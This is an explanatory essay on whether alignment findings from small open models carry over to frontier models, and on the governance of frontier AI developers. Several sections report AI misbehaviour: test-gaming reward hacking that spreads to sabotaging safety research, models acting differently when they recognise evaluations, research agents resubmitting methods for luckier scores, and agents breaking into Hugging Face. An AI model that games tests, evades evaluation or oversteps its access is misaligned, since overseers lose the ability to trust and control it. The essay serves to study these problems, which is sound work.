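For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), by contrast, comments at the end of pretraining were enough at both sizes, and the difference between the methods hardly changed with scale. The protection weakened when the team trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry lessons, which raised the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the lessons brought it back to about 2%. Frontier developers follow pretraining with far more reinforcement learning than anyone has applied to these models, and Minder and colleagues list its effect as an open problem.

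Instilling better values in pretraining may not prevent emergent misalignment either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Tice and colleagues' work on four models pretrained on different data mixes. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one best aligned beforehand.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Developers can also remove text from pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biological weapons knowledge, using a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The filter either discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, or had a small classifier check each one. The checking took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, but no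 better than chance on one format of questions about the removed subject.

Filtering pretraining data could plausibly work at any model size, because fine-tuning cannot bring back knowledge that a model never had. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

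A frontier model might still make up for the missing knowledge by inferring some of it from neighbouring areas of biology or by searching the web. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal vectors on harmful subjects. It stopped the small models from using dangerous information in the prompt, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both fine-tuned and given such information. The tests also measured knowledge through short questions, so they provide little evidence about whether a more capable model could help someone carry out an attack.

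A result from a frontier developer can also fail to replicate in a small model. Anthropic had reported success in a proof of concept that trained a model on false information about a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar method, training on documents with incorrect biology, and found no convincing benefit beyond filtering. They suspect that their documents were too disconnected to teach a coherent set of false beliefs, so the cause may be the method rather than the size of the model. Several frontier developers have said that they filter pretraining data, but when the paper appeared, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

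### The same intervention from 4 to 110 billion parameters

Some developers try to teach values in midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented task in which a model chooses a ship for a trading route. They trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when another ship is cheaper. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable, so the examples fit either motive, fairness or profit.

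The documents did not change the behavior of the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, however many it was given. GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of later cases where fairness and profit conflicted. Testing only the small model would again have led to the wrong conclusion.

But the larger model's motive was easy to overturn. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Models of 12 and 27 billion parameters showed the same sensitivity. Separately, in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

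*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for midtraining. A midtrained Qwen3-32B model kept its trained behaviour better under later fine-tuning than a model without midtraining. The experiment was a single run, and the later data was unrelated to the behaviour rather than contradicting it, so both results can be true. Frontier developers may also use better versions of midtraining than the public ones, as Baines and colleagues caution, so a failure in an open model cannot prove that the method fails at Anthropic or OpenAI.

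### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. If frontier models do this more than small ones, a remedy could appear to work equally well on both even though it changed only the small model. Anthropic reports that its newest models express more suspicion of being evaluated than its other recent models, but outsiders have not found a reliable way to predict this from model size.

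*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness increases regularly with model size across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes Qwen and finds no such pattern. It uses a simple classifier trained to detect from a model's internal vectors whether a prompt came from a test. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates test prompts from other prompts perfectly.

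| Family | Score by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.711 (0.5 billion), 0.792 (3 billion), 0.690 (7 billion), 0.754 (14 billion), 0.730 (32 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.756 (2 billion), 0.660 (9 billion), 0.586 (27 billion) |

The score rises and falls in Qwen but only falls in Gemma, so a forecast for a frontier model would depend heavily on which family the researcher had studied. The score measures whether the information is easy to read from the vectors, which may differ from whether the model acts on it.

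### Reward hacking in production training

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) in coding environments from the company's production training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it did not become misaligned more broadly.

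Outsiders do not have Anthropic's environments, so Jose and Stastny built a public substitute. It contains 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model can pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test runs. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, for 24 steps using a prompt that described the loopholes. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned, as measured by tests such as one in which a trading assistant could frame a human colleague. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

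Both the behaviour and the remedy therefore reappeared in a much smaller experiment. But Golechha and colleagues, who published their own environments in 2026, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested. The two outside teams used different models and tasks, and nobody has established which difference explains the conflicting results.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the idea in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but learning to cheat then made it more misaligned than it had without the documents. On the team's combined scale, where higher is worse, the runs scored 0.37–0.55 with the documents and 0.25–0.36 without them. Here too, the model's stated opinions poorly predicted the effect of later training. *It's Just a Small Weapon*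 (2026) reports a related failure in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which still learned to cheat after training meant to give it a good character.

Small experiments are well suited to studying how cheating begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which a program could check both whether the tests passed and whether the answer was actually correct. When 1% of the supervised examples showed cheating, open-weight models learned it, and reinforcement learning then made it more common and spread it to other tasks. A frontier developer that trains on millions of generated answers has good reason to check for cheating.

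These experiments cannot measure how much cheating happens in a production run, which depends on the developer's tasks. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports that its agents, like DeepSeek's, sometimes downloaded answers instead of working them out. Xiaomi closed these loopholes and had another agent search for more until it found none. Whether a frontier model learns to cheat may depend more on this kind of work than on the model's size, and only the developer can see how well the work was done.

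### Alignment research that uses frontier models

Outsiders may also need frontier models to do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could find new training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results. The team checked the best methods on tests the agents had never seen.

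The methods improved results on all ten problems in those tests, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is direct evidence that a method can carry over to a larger model, but the larger models were still small. For example, a method found on a 2-billion-parameter model and tested on one 4.7 times as large would have been tried only below 10 billion parameters.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favoured the agents. The team paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same tests. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts.

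Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, produced a model with an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet chose its data using the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, so the score may be too high. It also covers only the ten problems, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning.

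Outsiders could do much of this work. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, plus perhaps $480 for their GPUs at $2 an hour. A university could therefore run the experiments on small models for roughly $1,440. It could not have run the test on Opus 4.8, which required a checkpoint that only Anthropic had. If more agents and GPUs keep producing better methods, the companies that own the most of both will also have an advantage in alignment research, and they can use their newest models before anyone else.

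This approach may not soon replace other alignment research. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and new or rare failures have none. Each trial would also be much slower for failures that appear only after days of work. And the agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score, so people have to design checks on the results.

### Which questions small models can answer

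One clear example can show that something is possible. If an open model endorses its rules in conversation and then breaks them while carrying out tasks, conversation alone is not a safe test of a model's motives. Establishing how common or strong an effect is at the frontier takes more than one example, and some questions can be answered only by observing events that frontier developers alone can see.

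| What small models can do | Questions |
|---|---|
| Settle the question | Can narrow training cause broad misbehaviour? Can a small share of bad examples teach cheating? Does a safeguard on this open-weight model survive fine-tuning? |
| Suggest an answer | Will a remedy work on a much larger model? Should developers teach values early or late in pretraining? Does an effect grow with size? |
| Provide no direct evidence | How often does a frontier model cheat in its developer's own training? Does a remedy survive that training? Do new failures appear with abilities that small models lack? |

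The last question cannot be answered, partly because weak models are not capable enough for the necessary tests. When Minder and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice questions, the models chose the first option about 95% of the time, so the team had to average over different orderings of the options. Testing such a model for deception that requires planning over several days would make little sense.

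Negative results on small models call for particular caution. Training on insecure code or charter documents had little or no effect on the smallest models but a large effect on some bigger ones. Adding comments throughout pretraining helped the smaller model follow the constitution but hardly changed its choices in moral dilemmas, while the larger model's choices improved a great deal. When a promising experiment fails on a small model, funders have reason to support repeating it on a larger one before giving up on it.

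Being small and being open are also separate limitations. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, reacted to insecure code much as GPT-4o did. As long as companies keep publishing large models, outsiders can study the effects of size without a frontier developer's permission, but they cannot study the effects of that developer's private training data and environments.

### An experiment to measure transfer

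Nobody has yet tested a broad set of small-model findings on a frontier model according to a plan fixed in advance. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. An independent group selects about 100 alignment findings, including some that failed on small models, and fixes the tests before anyone sees a frontier result.
2. Outside teams repeat each finding on open models of several sizes from the same family, with several random seeds. They publish a numerical forecast for the frontier model.
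3. A frontier developer applies the same training to its best model and to smaller models built with its own recipe. If its small models already differ from open ones of the same size, the recipe is responsible, not the scale.
4. The developer repeats the tests after reinforcement learning, and evaluators check whether the results change when the model appears to recognise a test.
5. The group reports how many behaviours reappeared, how many remedies worked, and whether the forecasts were better than simply assuming the same effect as in the largest open model.

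Testing more behaviours gives a more precise estimate of how often they reappear in frontier models. If 16 of 20 reappeared, the true rate could plausibly lie between 56% and 94%. If 80 of 100 did, the range would narrow to about 71–87%.

Marin's team did something similar for pretraining when it published a forecast of its model's loss before the run. A forecast of alignment results would be cheap to test for fine-tuning, since a run like Betley and colleagues' costs under $100. Changes to pretraining are harder to test, because no developer will spend around a billion dollars on a frontier run for this purpose. A developer could test them on the mid-sized models it already trains to prepare for a large run, which would at least extend the evidence well beyond 3 billion parameters.

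If the forecasts proved accurate, funders would be justified in spending most of their money on open models. If behaviours usually reappeared in frontier models but remedies often failed there, outsiders could still discover problems cheaply, but they would need access to frontier models to find out how to fix them.

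## Whether fewer developers make alignment easier

An alignment method that works on frontier models reduces risk only if the companies that build them adopt it and take the time to apply it. Some people therefore welcome having few frontier developers, because a handful of companies can agree on safeguards and a government can supervise them. Others object that this leaves too few people in charge of a powerful technology. In 2026 the leading American developers said they wanted to slow down, but by early December they had not agreed on a common limit.

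### The case for a few developers

Suppose every developer has a 2% chance each year of losing control of a dangerous model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with five developers and 33% with twenty. This favours having fewer developers if a single failure can do great harm. But if other companies' models can contain the damage, each new developer adds a defender as well as a possible source of accidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

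Regulators also benefit from having few frontier developers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield argues that frontier training is easy to see because it needs huge data centres and scarce chips, so governments can concentrate on five to ten companies. The paper builds on work by Sastry and colleagues on governing AI through computing power. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each sensitive item under nuclear export controls.

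Under his plan, companies would notify the government before a large training run, and later might have to show that the run was acceptably safe. Auditors could look for undeclared runs by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is running something its owner has not reported, but the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Companies that refused to cooperate could lose access to advanced chips.

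### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute as a substitute for capability when deciding which models to regulate, because often nobody knows what a model can do until training is over. The EU AI Act applies stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. At Olmo 3's cost per FLOP, reaching these thresholds would cost about $19 million and $186 million.

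The table applies both lines to Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Model | Estimated compute | Above the EU line | Above California's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 6 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, yet the estimated training compute of both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 is below the European and Californian thresholds. These estimates are uncertain. Kimi K2.5 would cross the European threshold if its estimate were too low by a factor of just 1.7, but it is much further from California's.

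Better efficiency causes much of this. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in roughly 7 to 25 months, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Belfield explains that governments mean to raise the compute threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. But raising it would also exempt more models that are as capable as the ones that originally justified the rule. He concedes that large algorithmic gains, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his case.

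Distillation makes a model's training compute less informative because the total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's answers takes about 1/13,000 of the EU's compute threshold. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model a great deal with little compute, and scattered machines can do much of the work, so an inspector might find no single large run to examine.

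OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes thresholds based mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so a fall in loss from 1.54 to 1.30 lowers it from about 4.7 to 3.7. A perplexity threshold would cover an efficient developer that reached the same loss with less compute. But developers would have to measure perplexity on the same unpublished text and correct for their models' different vocabularies. The threshold could also miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which may make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, unlike planned compute, also can't be known for certain until the model exists.

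### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. The company cannot withdraw the model or make users install a safer version, and users can train away the model's refusals. Even filtering the pretraining data protects only against the subjects the developer thought to remove.

The number of developers matters because any one of them can make a dangerous model available to everyone. Even if ten companies kept such a model closed, an eleventh could make that precaution useless by openly releasing one of similar ability. Open models trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders some time to prepare, but only if they know which capabilities to expect.

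The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when an American export order led it to switch off two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski count open weights among the ways a country can protect itself from such decisions. Released weights can't be recalled, which makes an unsafe release so serious, but it also means that a hospital with its own copy of a safe model can keep using it whatever a foreign government orders.

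### The case for more developers

Every developer decides what its raters should reward and which values to write into its training documents. If most people use a few models, those decisions affect nearly everyone, and minorities whose preferences were averaged out in training have few alternatives. More developers would offer more choice, though perhaps less than one would expect from their number, because many distil from the same few models.

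A few people can also control a company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust with a public-benefit mission elects most of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also reads the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to accept risks that its safety staff would rather avoid.

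Adding competitors would probably not reduce commercial pressure, since they would also fear falling behind. That pressure is therefore a better argument for outside oversight than for more companies. New developers could also provide independent scrutiny, which is useful because a company may miss or play down its own mistakes, but embedded evaluators can provide some of that without a new developer.

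Regulation could keep the number of developers low. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture". His point is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with about 0.1% of its revenue from the first half of 2026, while a start-up might have to spend its whole budget. A high threshold for regulation exempts most start-ups, but it also exempts capable small models, which worry some safety advocates because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

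Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays another objection, from AI video company co-founder Brivael Le Pogam, that Amodei has no plan for keeping officials honest once they can halt a model. This is a fair concern about any agency with that power, though courts and legislatures already constrain regulators in other dangerous industries.

Having many model developers might not spread power widely. Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four of his market scenarios, and suppliers of chips and computing do well in every one. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let dominant companies absorb weaker ones. The number of developers could therefore fall even if no one chose to reduce it.

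### What the leading developers did in 2026

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in the first week of June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a federal framework, and two members of Congress from different parties had a draft bill. Anthropic also pledged that month to slow down if its competitors did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, recalls dismissing the pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

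In July, employees of frontier developers called for pacing in an open letter, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) argues for slowing down because of the break-in and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study.

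Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers responded within nine hours, endorsing a slower pace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. Fifty companies could hardly have responded so fast, so this is evidence that having few developers makes it easier to agree in principle.

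They did much less to carry it out. Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies set deadlines under the accord, agreeing to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

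Meanwhile, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 17 November. They had trained these models earlier, so the releases are weak evidence of the pace of new training. METR provides more direct evidence. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of an Associated Press report.

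On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research runs continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

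Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check the original start date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. But the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements to investors carry legal penalties, so even this critic believes there was a real delay.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short and optimistically supposes that self-improving AI will take six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would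 add 12 to 18 months, reaching the lower end of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. The actual delay could be shorter, because staff could continue the work with the previous model during each wait.

### Why agreement did not become a common pause

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, describes four ways to arrange a pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities. These are useful for gauging what happened in 2026.

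| Arrangement | Nearest event in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure | OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay |
| Developers agree in advance on conditions for pausing | No public agreement; the accord's deadlines concern controls and audits |
| One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its findings do not trigger a pause |
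| The law requires tests and pauses | Amodei proposed legislation; Congress had not passed any by early December |

The companies competed on the pace of development rather than coordinating to slow it. They got no further than the top row, and each pause was one company's decision about its own work. They coordinated more successfully on outside inspection and internal controls, which were smaller sacrifices than losing a lead.

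Antitrust law is one obstacle to coordination, because rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. An essay in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages even useful cooperation on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. Another obstacle is verification. When rivals are a few months apart, a company that pauses for six weeks loses much of its lead if the others continue, and it has no way to confirm that they have stopped. This problem can arise as easily among five companies as among fifty, although five are much easier to inspect.

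Having few developers was not enough for the companies to agree on a pause without a law or a reliable way to check compliance, but it could still help. The companies also had little time to act, since only eleven weeks separated Amodei's two essays.

### Developers outside the group

The White House named SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the accord's signers at the December meeting, so the accord does not cover the Chinese developers. One of these, Moonshot, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the month that Anthropic had originally planned to begin pretraining. The model was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. If every American developer lost six weeks and Moonshot lost none, a 93-day gap could shrink to about 51 days. It might shrink by less, because followers that distil from the leaders' models would also have to wait for better ones.

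Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months at most, which limits how long the United States can slow down alone and still keep its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very low will take many years of slower development, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause first, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

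The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an agreement among democracies is too narrow for risks of this size. It proposes a United Nations process to design verification, including a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have wider legitimacy, but the two states with the leading developers would have to accept its decisions.

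### Public and shared frontier development

Governments could also build frontier models themselves. The proposals range from one project shared by allied countries to small national ones. The table's cost estimates for the regional and national projects are based on Anthropic's spending and Olmo 3's cost per FLOP.

| Project | Rough cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, its allies and companies run frontier training together | Hundreds of billions of dollars in total by 2030 | It replaces several centres of power with one, and rivals may answer with their own |
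| A region pools its money and chips | About $12 billion a year for research computing, rising quickly | It may remain behind the leaders |
| A country trains a fully open model, as Switzerland did with Apertus | About $12 million in computing for one model | The model is too weak to reveal problems that appear only at the frontier |

Belfield, who proposes the allied project, estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. The partners would start with a pilot, invest more if it worked, bring in the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. He expects this project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. That depends on who controls it, since a government can also put speed before safety when it fears a rival.

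A regional project would have continuing costs. The $12 billion annual figure is twice Anthropic's estimated compute bill for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that frontier costs multiply by 2 to 3.5 each year, so the annual bill could reach $24–42 billion a year later, excluding staff and buildings. They also note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. A region might get more for its money from a somewhat weaker model that its own researchers could examine freely.

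### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle some of this dispute. Researchers can measure how many capable models fall below a compute threshold, and inspectors can find out whether companies keep their promises to pause. But nobody can safely test at full scale whether one failure could cause a catastrophe or whether other systems would contain it. People will have to act on judgement, and reasonable people may start from very different estimates.

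Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Lifland and Amodei disagree about the empirical question of how much time alignment needs, but also about how much risk to accept for the sake of medical progress and a lead over authoritarian states. OpenAI would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence even if it were perfectly aligned, because people might no longer control it. That is a choice about how people should live, which alignment experiments cannot settle. Someone who fears a lasting monopoly more than an accident could accept the calculation with the 2% risk and still prefer twenty developers to five.
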